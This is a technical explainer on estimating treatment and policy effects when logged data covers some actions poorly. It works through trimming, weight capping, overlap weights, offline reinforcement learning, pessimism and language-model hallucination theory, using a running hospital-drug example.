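The hospital can still use the trimmed answer to compare policies that cover all its patients. Bonvini and colleagues point out that trimming amounts to comparing two policies that treat the well-covered people differently and leave the others with their usual treatment. Here, "B for everyone" has a value of 0.76, and "A for mild patients, B for severe ones" has a value of 0.68. The difference over the whole hospital is 8 points, rather than the 10 points among mild patients, because the policies differ only for mild patients, who make up four-fifths of the total.

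Trimming can be drastic, as it was with the job-training data. In the year before the program, the trainees earned about $1,500 on average, compared with about $19,000 in the survey group. The best cutoff, 0.066, left 312 of the 2,675 people. Crump and colleagues calculated that this reduced the variance by a factor of 160,000, mainly because the data could barely answer the original question. Estimates for differently chosen groups differed even on whether the training raised or lowered earnings, although all were imprecise.

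Trimming can also make it hard to say which patients a result applies to. A doctor would not recognize "people with an estimated propensity between 0.1 and 0.9" as a group. Membership also depends on how the doctors in the log chose treatments, so the same rule would select different kinds of patients at another hospital.

### Capping the weights

Capping, also called truncation, keeps every patient but limits how much weight each one can have. The analyst replaces any propensity below a chosen minimum with that minimum. *On Adaptive Propensity Score Truncation in Causal Inference* (Ju, Schwab and van der Laan, 2017) gives 0.025 to 0.975 as an example of a common range and notes that other analysts set the limits by percentile.

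With a minimum of 0.025, each of the two severe patients on A has a weight of 40 instead of 100. One patient's outcome can then change the estimated value of giving everyone A by at most 4 percentage points instead of 10. But the estimate becomes biased, because the two patients now stand for 80 severe patients when the hospital has 200. If half of all severe patients would recover on A, the estimate would be 6 points too low on average.

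Dividing by the total of the weights removes this shortfall but creates an imbalance, with severe patients making up about 9% of the weighted group on A and 20% of the weighted group on B. The comparison therefore favours drug A, and this is the kind of imbalance that weighting was supposed to remove. The capped result doesn't exactly answer a question about any one group of patients, although capping appears to keep the original question.

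A lower cap makes the estimate steadier but more biased. Ju and colleagues argue that nobody can know the best cap in advance because it depends on the data and the estimation method. One procedure they describe randomly splits the data in half, compares the capped estimate from one half with an estimate from the other, and uses the difference to judge the bias. They also propose a more elaborate method that chooses the cap based on how it affects the final estimate, and report that it did best in their simulations. But the evidence about bias comes mostly from the same few heavily weighted records that made the estimate unstable. Where the data has a complete gap, capping does nothing because there are no records to reweight.

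### Overlap weights

Trimming counts a patient with a propensity of 0.11 fully and a patient with 0.09 not at all. A smoother option weights each patient by the probability of the drug they did not get. Patients with propensity p then count, on average, in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and shrinks to zero at 0 and 1. Patients with a propensity of 0.1 count about a third as much as those with 0.5.

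Crump and colleagues showed that these proportions give the lowest variance when outcomes are equally noisy. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky later popularized the approach under the name "overlap weights".

In the version of the log with two severe patients on A, those two have a weight of 0.99 each and the 198 severe patients on B have 0.01 each, so the weights on each side add up to 1.98. The weights of mild patients add up to 200 on each side, so severe patients make up about 1% of both weighted groups. Unlike capping, this keeps the comparison fair. In the original log, severe patients have a weight of zero, and the answer is the same 10 points as with trimming.

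The answer applies to patients whose doctors could easily have chosen either drug. These patients can be interesting to study because doctors seem most in need of advice about them. But the group has no sharp boundary, and someone reading the average may not realize that severe patients contributed almost nothing to it.

### Nudging the propensities

All the questions so far involve comparing two drugs as if a hospital could give either one to every patient in the group. The statistician Edward Kennedy introduced incremental interventions in 2019 to study the effect of a more modest change, in which everyone becomes somewhat more or less likely to get a treatment.

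The analyst multiplies the odds of treatment by a chosen number δ. A propensity of p then becomes

q = δp / (δp + 1 − p).

If δ is 2, a propensity of 0.5 rises to 0.67 and one of 0.01 rises to about 0.02. Propensities of 0 and 1 don't change. The new policy never takes an action the logging policy could not have taken, so the method doesn't need positivity.

In the original hospital log, 72% of patients recovered. If the odds of getting drug A doubled, two-thirds of mild patients would get it instead of half, while all severe patients would still get B. The recovery rate would fall to 70.7%. Halving the odds instead would raise it to 73.3%. An analyst can repeat the calculation for many values of δ and plot the recovery rates as a curve.

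The weights also stay bounded. A treated patient counts δ/(δp + 1 − p) times and an untreated one counts 1/(δp + 1 − p) times. When δ is 2, no patient can count more than twice, however small the propensity p is. With a very large δ, the weights can become extreme again, because the new policy is close to treating everyone who could get the treatment.

Bonvini and colleagues give the example of mental health services for people on probation. A court may require some of them to attend, and others would almost never go. No realistic program would make everyone attend, but paying for bus fares might raise the odds. An incremental intervention may describe that kind of decision better than a comparison between everyone attending and no one attending. It can't be used to work out whether the hospital should start giving drug A to severe patients, because their propensity in the original log is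 zero and multiplying it still gives zero.

### Who gets dropped?

The main objection to these methods is that the people with little or no influence on the answer may matter most. In the hospital, they are the sickest patients, so trimming produces a precise answer about the 800 people whose prospects were already fairly good.

*Climate Variability Modulates the Impact of Price Spikes on Food Insecurity* (2026) kept only observations with propensities between 0.2 and 0.8, about 56% of the total. Price stress is more likely where there is conflict, displacement or bad weather for farming. This suggests that many of the dropped observations came from places in crisis, where a reader would most want to know how a price spike affects hunger.

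The losses are sometimes milder. *Evaluating Program Sequences with Double Machine Learning* (2025), a study of Swiss programs for unemployed people, dropped 7% of its sample. The people it dropped had longer histories of unemployment and had received more government support, so they were probably among the harder cases, but overall they differed moderately from the rest.

Crump and colleagues reply that a precise answer to a narrower question can be more useful than a vague answer to a broad one. Researchers often accept a narrower answer in randomized experiments too, since the volunteers seldom represent the whole population. A narrow answer is also enough for some questions, such as whether a drug harms anybody, because clear evidence of harm in one group shows that it does. Crump and colleagues suggest that researchers report both the original and the trimmed estimates.

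There is some evidence that trimming improves accuracy as well as precision. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compared estimates from ordinary records with the result of an experiment on the same product. Trimming removed 32% of the ordinary records. Without trimming, the simple difference between users and non-users was much further from the experimental result, and even the better methods gave estimates that were somewhat too high.

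This seems a good defence as long as the decision concerns the people who remain. If it concerns everyone, the important question is how different the dropped people would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The overall effect is

(share kept × effect among those kept) + (share dropped × effect among those dropped).

The overall effect is zero only if the effect among the people dropped has the opposite sign to the effect among those kept, and its size equals the size of the kept group's effect multiplied by the share kept and divided by the share dropped. The table applies this to the examples above.

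| Data | Share dropped | Opposite effect among the dropped that would cancel the result |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Program Sequences with Double Machine Learning* | 7% | 13 times as large |
| The hospital | 20% | 4 times as large |
| *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* | 32% | 2.1 times as large |
| *Climate Variability Modulates the Impact of Price Spikes on Food Insecurity* | 44% | 1.3 times as large |
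| Job training, in Crump and colleagues | 88% | 0.13 times as large |

In the Swiss study, the dropped people could hardly reverse the average. In the hospital, drug A would need a 40-point advantage among severe patients to reverse it, which is the upper end of the worst-case bounds. In the job-training data, a small opposite effect among the dropped people would cancel the result. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) trimmed those data again under several rules, which kept 11% to 16% of the people, and concluded that none recovered the effect for the full group.

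*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) formalizes this reasoning. It splits the average effect into a part from the well-covered region and a part from the rest, then calculates the largest bias that trimming could have caused. The analyst can then keep the precision gained by trimming and report this possible bias alongside the estimate. Like the smoothness bounds, the calculation needs an explicit assumption about how far effects outside the well-covered region can differ from those inside it.

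A conclusion can also depend on the trimming cutoff. *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (2026) tested whether aspirin works equally well in different countries. Patients within each country were randomly assigned to get aspirin or not, so the two groups overlapped well. But some kinds of patients were rare in some countries, which made the comparison between countries depend on a few large weights. With a cutoff of 0.05, the test found a difference between countries at the usual 5% level (p = 0.046), but with a cutoff of 0.10, it did not.

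## What does a learning system do where its logs are silent?

A statistician can leave severe patients out of a study, but a system that prescribes drugs has to do something when one comes in, even if its logs contain no such patients. If nobody has specified what it should do, its behaviour depends on the training method, and sometimes on a detail as small as how the hospital scores outcomes.

### Learning a policy with inverse propensity weighting

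Engineers can use inverse propensity weighting to learn a policy as well as to evaluate one. A program estimates the value of each candidate policy from the log and keeps the one with the highest estimate. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, examined what happens when some actions have a propensity of zero. For a policy q, the error from these gaps, which came up earlier in words, is

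error = − average over situations x of [sum over untried actions a of q(a | x) × m(x, a)],

where m(x, a) is the average reward the action would have earned. Leaving untried actions out amounts to giving each of them a reward of exactly zero. Whether that makes them look bad or good depends on where zero lies on the scale.

The table shows the estimates for two policies under two ways of scoring the same patients.

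| Policy | Recovery 1, failure 0 | Recovery 0, failure −1 |
|---|---|---|
| B for everyone | 0.76 | −0.24 |
| B for mild, A for severe | 0.64 | −0.16 |

If recovery is scored as 1 and failure as 0, the missing outcomes count as failures, so the program gives severe patients drug B. If recovery is instead scored as 0 and failure as −1, the missing outcomes count as recoveries, and the program prescribes drug A to every severe patient, even if none would recover on it.

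Sachdeva and colleagues define a policy's support divergence, D, as the share of its decisions that would use an untried action:

D(q) = average over situations x of [sum over untried actions a of q(a | x)].

D is 0 for "B for everyone" and 0.2 for the mixed policy. Adding a constant c to every reward changes each policy's true value by c, but it changes the estimate by only c × (1 − D). Subtracting 1 therefore lowers the first estimate by 1 and the second by 0.8. The order of the estimates reverses whenever the hospital subtracts more than 0.6, because the program then assigns A a higher recovery rate than the 60% recorded for B.

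Dividing by the sum of the weights makes the ranking independent of the scale, but here it leads to a worse choice. The mixed policy's severe patients drop out of the average, so it scores 0.64/0.8 = 0.80 and ranks first under either scoring.

More data doesn't help. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that for any set of candidate policies that includes the logging policy, there is some pattern of rewards under which the method can go badly wrong even with an infinite log. The policy it picks can fall short of the best candidate by at least

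(highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) × (largest support divergence among the candidates).

For the hospital's gap, that is 1 × 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The hospital's recorded outcomes rule out the worst case, but wrongly giving A to severe patients could still lose 12 points. One badly covered candidate is enough to cause the problem, and a neural network that can give any action any probability introduces many of them.

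### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to forbid untried actions, so that the system can never give A to a severe patient. This resembles trimming, except that it keeps the severe patients and removes only drug A as an option for them. It removes the bias, but it also rules out an untried action that did very well in similar cases. Before every decision, the system must also check what the old logging policy would have done, and after several rounds of retraining it would have to check a series of old policies.

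Another remedy is to fill in the missing rewards, either with the lowest possible reward, which corresponds to the lower worst-case bound, or with a regression model's prediction, which is extrapolation. Plain weighting already counts missing rewards as zero, so it matches the first option when the lowest possible reward is zero.

Sachdeva and colleagues also propose restricting the candidates to policies whose support divergence is below a chosen limit. A limit of 0.05 would let the hospital give A to at most a quarter of its severe patients. This softer kind of trimming allows some exposure to the gap and caps the error it can cause, but it doesn't improve the estimates inside the gap. With failures scored as −1, the program would still give A to the full quarter of severe patients.

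The limit is easy to check because, on average, the weights in the log come to 1 − D per record. This is why the hospital's weights added up to 800 instead of 1,000 in the earlier check. In practice, the program enforces the limit by adding a constant to every reward, which uses the same quirk that caused the trouble.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested these remedies on two datasets. In the first, each action assigned one of ten labels to an image, and the right label earned a reward of 1. In the second, they treated eight measurements in each credit-card record as the rewards for eight possible actions. They made gaps by deleting every action with a propensity below 1%, and they varied the logging policy until about 80% of actions were missing.

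Plain weighting got worse as the gaps grew, and much worse when the researchers shifted the credit-card rewards from a 0-to-1 scale to a −1-to-0 scale. Forbidding untried actions also did poorly, probably because the best action was often among the forbidden ones. Restricting the policies worked well on both datasets. On the images, the restricted policy chose the right label about 88% of the time with 43% of actions missing and about 85% with 81% missing.

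A "doubly robust" method, which combines a reward model with weighting, also did well. But weighting can correct the model only where the log has records. When the researchers gave the reward model fewer measurements, the doubly robust method and the other methods that relied on the model became much less accurate, while policy restriction was unaffected. These results are encouraging, but the missing actions were ones to which the logging policy already gave a low probability. A log that leaves out good actions because of an old rule could be harder to learn from.

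*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) suggests using each person's earlier situation. A patient who is severe today may have been mild last month, and some of last month's mild patients did get A. The method can then compare patients by last month's condition, where there is overlap. It requires the reward model's error to be the same for everyone with the same earlier condition and the same drug, whatever their condition is now. The hospital has no records that could test this for severe patients on A.

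### Overestimation in Q-learning

So far, each patient has needed only one decision. In many tasks, each action changes the situation in which the system must act next. Q-learning is a standard method for such tasks. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in situation s and makes the best choices afterwards. For each record in which action a earned reward r and led to situation s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards

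r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Researchers call this bootstrapping, because the method builds one estimate from another.

Suppose the hospital's log includes some mild patients whose doctors waited a week before treating them. These patients became severe, then got B, and 60% of them recovered. Patients who got B while still mild recovered 80% of the time. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning might go wrong as follows:

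1. Q(severe, B) settles at 0.6. Q(severe, A) has no records to correct it, so it keeps its random starting value, which happens to be 0.9.
2. The method takes the highest value available to severe patients, which is 0.9.
3. It copies that value back to the earlier decision, so Q(mild, wait) becomes 0.9.
4. Treating a mild patient at once with B is worth only 0.8, so the system learns to wait until the patient is severe.

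The log has enough records of both waiting and treating to show that waiting is worse. But the system ranks waiting higher because it relies on a wrong estimate for an action nobody took.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that when values are stored in a table, Q-learning from a log gives the same answer as if every untried action ended the task and gave a reward equal to its starting value. A neural network doesn't keep a separate starting value for each action, but its estimates for untried actions still go uncorrected, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

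These guesses can be too low or too high, but taking the highest one favours the overestimates. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) gives the standard inequality: the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the average estimates. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average about 1.5. With a hundred such actions it will average about 2.5, so the overestimate grows with the number of actions.

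Bootstrapping then passes the error backwards. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows that the error in a value is at most the new error from the latest update plus γ times the largest expected error in the next situation. If each update adds at most ε and γ is 0.99, the total can reach 100ε. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) uses a simpler limit without discounting, in which the error is at most ε times the number of chained updates. This is one reason to learn values for blocks of actions, since longer blocks mean fewer updates in the chain.

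If a system that can act during training overrates an action, it can try the action, get a lower reward than it predicted and lower its estimate. An offline-trained system can't try the action during training, so it never gets the reward that would correct its estimate.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two systems used the same learning algorithm and the same growing set of records, but only one controlled the robot. The other did much worse in every trial. In another, they trained a system on a million steps from an expert controller. It soon began choosing actions the expert never took, its value estimates rose sharply, and it failed to learn the task.

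Kumar and colleagues found a similar problem in a system trained on expert data for a simulated running robot. Its estimates of total reward were positive and enormous, but the actual total was negative. Adding more data of the same kind didn't fix this.

Fujimoto and colleagues responded by limiting the system to actions resembling those in the log. Their method matched or beat the logging policy in all their tests. Kumar and colleagues objected that staying close to the log is too strict when the logging policy was poor or random. They proposed ruling out only actions whose propensity falls below a threshold and letting the system choose freely among the rest. *SMAC* (2026) reports that value errors are still the main problem for offline methods. Many current methods address these errors through pessimism, deliberately giving low values to poorly recorded actions.

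### Compounding errors in imitation

A system can avoid estimating values by copying the actions in the log. Nothing in its training then favours untried actions, but it can still end up in a situation the log doesn't cover. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. The driver almost never drifted towards the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back. A small steering error takes the car slightly off the driver's usual path, where its next action is less reliable and can take it further off.

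A simple calculation shows how quickly this can get worse. Suppose the system makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and every step from then on goes wrong. Over T steps, the expected number of bad steps is

sum from t = 1 to T of [1 − (1 − ε)^t], which is roughly εT²/2 when εT is small.

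With a mistake rate of 1%, the system makes about 0.5 bad steps in a run of 10 but about 37 in a run of 100. In a test on held-out recordings, it would make only one bad step in 100, because the recordings contain only situations the driver reached.

The system does much better if it can recover from mistakes. If each mistake causes about five bad steps before the car is back on course, a run of 100 steps has at most about five bad steps. Recordings of a driver who sometimes drifts and then corrects may be more useful than recordings of perfect driving. More perfect recordings may lower ε, but they contain no examples of recovery for the car to learn from.

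Imitation can work well despite compounding errors. In the robot experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues, plain imitation did best when all the data came from an expert. It did poorly when the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time, because it copied the bad actions along with the good ones.

### Rare facts in language models

A language model faces a similar risk of drifting, since each word it generates depends partly on its earlier ones. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a reason for errors that doesn't depend on drift. They study hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, and focus on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If the training corpus never mentions a person's birthday, a model can't work it out from the rest of the text.

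The corpus gives a clue to how many such facts are missing. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once is an estimate of the probability that the next example will be about an unseen fact. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. If a fact has probability p of appearing in each of N examples, it adds, on average, p(1 − p)^(N−1) to this share and p(1 − p)^N to the probability of meeting an unseen fact. The estimate works because these two amounts are almost equal for rare facts.

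Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is an estimate of how often questions will concern people the corpus never mentioned, so the people mentioned once aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

The full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

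error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here, s is the share of examples whose fact appears once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of examples, and δ measures poor calibration. If s is 20% and δ is 0, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion.

Calibration means that the model gives high probabilities to its own output about as often as it gives them to real text. Pretraining tends to produce this, because rescaling a miscalibrated model's probabilities would make it fit the text better. A calibrated model has to leave some probability for facts it hasn't seen, and because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, most of that probability goes to errors.

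The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be stated in only one way, and that users ask about the same things the text covers. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The assumption that facts follow no pattern is more restrictive, because much of what people ask a model can be worked out from other text.

The result also doesn't make hallucinations inevitable in a finished product. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no such errors, though it would lose calibration. Post-training could move a model in that direction, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday scores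 better on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses 9 points and "I don't know" still earns 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. As in the hospital, where zero falls on the scale affects what the system does without evidence.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained simple models on facts about films to test the link between rare facts and hallucination. As the share of facts appearing only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut one model's hallucinations by about 40%, apparently because it became overconfident about the repeated facts and generated uncertain ones less often.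 But late repetition increased hallucinations in two GPT-2 models, so it isn't a dependable fix.

Going beyond the data can be useful when unseen facts follow patterns. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, treat all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this assumption leaves almost no room for discovery, and they extend the theory by adding a group of more plausible candidates. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model should make about one discovery for every hallucination within that group.

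To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two language models on known materials and asked them for the formulas of materials added to a database later. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. The models found more of the new formulas when that share was larger, even when the total number of combinations stayed the same. On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, a larger share led the models to produce more correct formulas but also more false ones. Patterns like these in training data might also let a model work out some of what developers had removed from it.

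## How much coverage does an offline learner need?

Positivity is only a minimum requirement, so theorists also measure coverage with a number, the concentrability coefficient. Let d(s, a) be the share of a target policy's decisions that consist of taking action a in situation s, and let μ(s, a) be the share of the log's records with that situation and action. The coefficient is

C = the largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a) over all situations s and actions a.

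The smallest possible value of C is 1, which means the log looks exactly as if the target policy had produced it. In the hospital, B for a mild patient would make up 80% of decisions under "give everyone B" but makes up 40% of the log, a ratio of 2. B for a severe patient makes up 20% of both, a ratio of 1. C is the larger of the two ratios, 2. For "give everyone A", C is infinite because no severe patient got A. If two of them had, C would be 0.2/0.002, or 100.

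With one decision per patient, C is the largest weight in inverse propensity weighting. In longer tasks, it also reflects how the target policy changes which situations come up. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that under favourable conditions, the error in a policy's estimated value is roughly proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of records. Estimating the value of a policy with a C of 100 therefore takes about 50 times as many records as estimating the value of a policy with a C of 2 to the same accuracy.

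### Long tasks

Suppose a treatment involves 20 weekly choices between two drugs, and the doctors toss a coin each time. Every propensity is 0.5, which is the best possible case for positivity with two options. But any given sequence of 20 choices has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Inverse propensity weighting multiplies the weekly weights, so a patient who followed the target policy throughout gets a weight of about a million, and everyone else gets zero. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon, where the horizon is the number of steps. The weights stay manageable only if the target policy is very close to the logging policy. For example, if no weekly weight is above 1.05, the product over 20 weeks is at most about 2.65.

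A learner can do much better when different sequences lead to the same situations. Suppose all that matters each week is whether the patient's current condition is mild or severe. Then there are four combinations of condition and drug, and 1,000 patients supply 20,000 records of them. The learner can estimate what each drug does in each condition and chain the estimates together, even if no patient followed the whole plan.

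This shortcut requires the Markov property, meaning that the current situation includes everything relevant about the past. If a drug's effect depends on every drug the patient took before, the situation has to include the full history, and the coefficient goes back up to about a million. Jiang and Xie point out that no logging policy can avoid this when each sequence leads to its own situation. With a million sequences, at least one makes up no more than a millionth of the log.

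Some tasks with a huge number of situations are easier than this. If what happens next depends only on d features of the situation and action, and depends on them linearly, then some log exists for which C is at most d times the number of actions for every target policy. With 10 features and two drugs, C would be at most 20.

### Covering every policy or one good one

Older theorems usually assume all-policy coverage, meaning C is limited for every policy the learner might consider. A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value can miss the best policy by underrating it or by overrating the one it picks. Nobody knows in advance which policy it will pick, so the log has to cover all of them.

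Few logs provide this much coverage. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives the example of Go, where almost any position can arise under some policy. If a log covers all positions evenly, C grows with the number of positions. Recordings of human drivers are narrower and mostly cover what human drivers do.

Single-policy coverage requires only that C is small for one good policy. The hospital's log meets this requirement for "give everyone B", but it doesn't provide all-policy coverage, because C is infinite for any policy that gives A to a severe patient. In games between two competing players, the log must cover more than each player's best strategy, because the learner must also know how that strategy does against the other strategies an opponent might choose.

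Under some theorems, a log can have good coverage of actions that nobody took. If values are linear in known features, the log only has to cover the features, not every combination of them. Suppose the hospital assumes that severity lowers the value by the same amount on both drugs. One of Jiang and Xie's formulas for linear models then gives a coefficient of 2.8 instead of infinity for "give everyone A". The log hasn't changed, so the lower number comes entirely from the assumption.

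### Pessimism with two actions

Pessimism can make single-policy coverage sufficient. For example, a learner choosing between two actions with outcomes scored from 0 to 1 could subtract 1/√n from each action's average score, where n is the number of times that action was tried.

| Action | Trials | Average | Penalty | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Second | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

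A learner that compares averages picks the second action, while a pessimistic learner picks the first. The second may still be better. If its average stayed at 0.80, the pessimistic learner would switch to it after 19 trials, but an offline learner can't run the remaining 15.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner can choose badly when it picks the action with the highest average reward in the log. In the paper's example, the best action always earns 0.5 and fills most of the log. The other actions each earn 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the log has very few trials of them. If ten such actions have one trial each, there is a 94% chance that at least one has a perfect average, and the learner then picks an action worth only 0.25. The paper proves that for a log of any size above 500 records,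 some problem of this kind causes a large loss, even when the best action makes up more than 90% of the log.

Pessimism avoids this as long as every low estimate is at or below the action's true average. The chosen action is then worth at least its low estimate, which is at least as high as any other action's low estimate. The learner can therefore fall short of another action by at most the difference between that action's true average and its low estimate. This difference is small for a well-recorded action but can be large for a rare one. In the table, the learner is guaranteed at least 0.57. If the second action is worth 0.80, the learner may lose up to 0.23 without violating the guarantee.

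(A penalty of one over the square root of the count is fairly mild. The true average can be below the low estimate up to about 14% of the time. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a larger penalty, which grows with the number of actions and the confidence required.)

Pessimism also differs from minimax regret, the rule under which the hospital would give drug A to a random 40% of severe patients. A pessimistic learner picks the policy whose worst possible value is highest. Giving A to any severe patient lowers that worst value, so the learner gives it to none of them, and the hospital's future logs will have the same gap. Jiang and Xie describe another version, which picks the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a reference, such as the doctors' usual practice. The chosen policy is never worse than the reference if the learner's set of possible models includes the true one.

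### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this idea to tasks with several steps. Their method, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backwards:

1. For each situation and action, it estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the next situation. After the last step, that value is zero.
2. It subtracts a penalty large enough to cover the likely error in the estimate.
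3. It moves any result outside the possible range to the nearest limit, so no value is below zero.
4. In each situation, it picks the action with the highest result. That result becomes the situation's value in the calculation for the step before.

In the earlier example, Q-learning delayed treatment because it valued an untried drug at 0.9. Pessimistic value iteration would value that drug at 0 for severe patients. With the same penalty as in the table, it would value drug B at about 0.53 for severe patients (200 records) and 0.75 for mild ones (400 records), so treating mild patients at once would score higher than waiting.

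If the penalties do cover the errors, the method guarantees that

value of the best policy − value of the learned policy ≤ 2 × the total penalty, on average, along the best policy's path.

Jin and colleagues state this for the best policy, and Jiang and Xie give a version for any policy. The theorem guarantees only that the learner can nearly match any policy that the log covers well. For "give everyone B", the right-hand side is about 0.11. For the mixed policy that gives A to severe patients, it is 0.48, because the penalty for the untried combination is 1. A guarantee of coming within 48 percentage points of that policy is of no use to the hospital.

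The theorem holds even when coverage is poor, though the limit is then larger. It assumes that the logged rewards are the right ones.

Jin and colleagues divide the loss of a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate into two parts. The first, spurious correlation, arises when a few lucky records raise an action's estimate and so lead the learner to choose it. Pessimism removes this part. The second, intrinsic uncertainty, comes from a shortage of records along the best policy's path, and no method can remove it. They prove that for tasks that are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on their upper limit on the pessimistic learner's loss in the worst case by more than a factor that depends mainly on the number of features and steps.

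An offline learner can still do better than the people who produced the log. The hospital's doctors achieved a 72% recovery rate, while giving everyone B, which the log covers well, would achieve 76%. In longer tasks, a learner can also combine the good start of one patient's treatment with the good finish of another's. Che writes that no algorithm can outperform the behaviour in the data without further interaction. This seems right if that behaviour means the best policy the log covers, but not if it means the logging policy's average result, which Jin and colleagues show a pessimistic learner can exceed.

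### From imitation to offline reinforcement learning

Rashidinejad and colleagues use C*, the coefficient of the best policy, to connect imitation with offline reinforcement learning. If C* is 1, the log comes from an expert who always followed the best policy, so the learner can copy the expert. As C* rises, the log may contain more behaviour that departs from the best policy, and the learner needs the rewards to tell good actions from bad ones.

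For tasks with a single decision and S possible situations (at least two), their pessimistic method has an average loss of at most about

√(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N,

ignoring constants and logarithms, where N is the number of records. The S/N part comes from situations in which the log happens to contain no example of the best action. The square root comes from noise in the estimated rewards, and it disappears when C* is 1. With 10 situations and 10,000 records, the formula gives 0.001 for expert data and about 0.033 when C* is 2. Halving the loss takes twice as many records in the first case and nearly four times as many in the second.

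The method reaches these rates without being given C*, which matters because calculating C* requires already knowing the best policy. No other method can do much better in the worst case, whatever C* is.

The larger the penalty, the more closely the method resembles imitation. With no penalty, it picks the action with the highest average, while a very large penalty makes it pick the action with the most records, which is a simple form of imitation. When there is only one situation, no single penalty size is ideal for every log. If the best action makes up more than half of the log, copying the most common action makes the loss shrink exponentially as N grows. A penalty large enough to match that rate does badly on more mixed logs. For tasks with several steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove rates close to the best possible for expert logs and for clearly mixed ones, but only conjecture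 them for logs that are nearly expert.

### When good coverage is not enough

In large tasks, the exact same situation rarely appears twice, so the learner has to choose a value function from a class of candidates, such as the functions a neural network can represent. Good coverage and a class that contains the right answer are enough for ordinary prediction. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that they are not enough for offline reinforcement learning, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

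Their proof uses an abstract example that can be retold in medical terms. A hospital can treat a patient itself, with a known recovery rate of 37.5%, or refer the patient to a network, which picks one of its member clinics at random. The log has separate records of where referred patients went and of what happened to patients at a huge number of clinics, members and non-members alike. Patients at member clinics either recover or don't. Patients at other clinics either don't recover or move to a distant facility, and the log contains no results from that facility. Here are two possible worlds:

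| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics that belong to the network | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Recovery rate at member clinics | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Transfer rate at other clinics | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recoveries among all clinic records | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Transfers among all clinic records | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better choice for the hospital | Treat | Refer |

The overall figures are the same in both worlds, but the right decision is different. To tell them apart, the learner has to match records, such as a referral to a clinic and a record of that clinic's results. If there are far more clinics than records, such matches almost never occur.

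Foster and colleagues prove that the number of records needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of situations, so a thousand times as many clinics would raise this minimum tenfold. The minimum can grow without limit even though C is never more than 16 and the learner has only two value functions to choose from, one for each world. If the log followed referred patients to their outcomes, a few dozen of them would probably settle the question.

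Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage, because the log includes situations that no policy can reach. Che compares this to data in which somebody has put a cleaning robot on a shelf it could never reach by itself. Most real logs come from policies that somebody used, and a second theorem covers logs in which policies generated all the data. The minimum is lower for these logs, but it still grows without limit as the number of situations, the coefficient C and the length of the task all increase.

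Both theorems concern logs of separate steps. Che reports that Tkachuk and colleagues found a way around the problem in 2024 for logs of whole histories, provided that the log covers every policy and that every policy's value is linear in known features.

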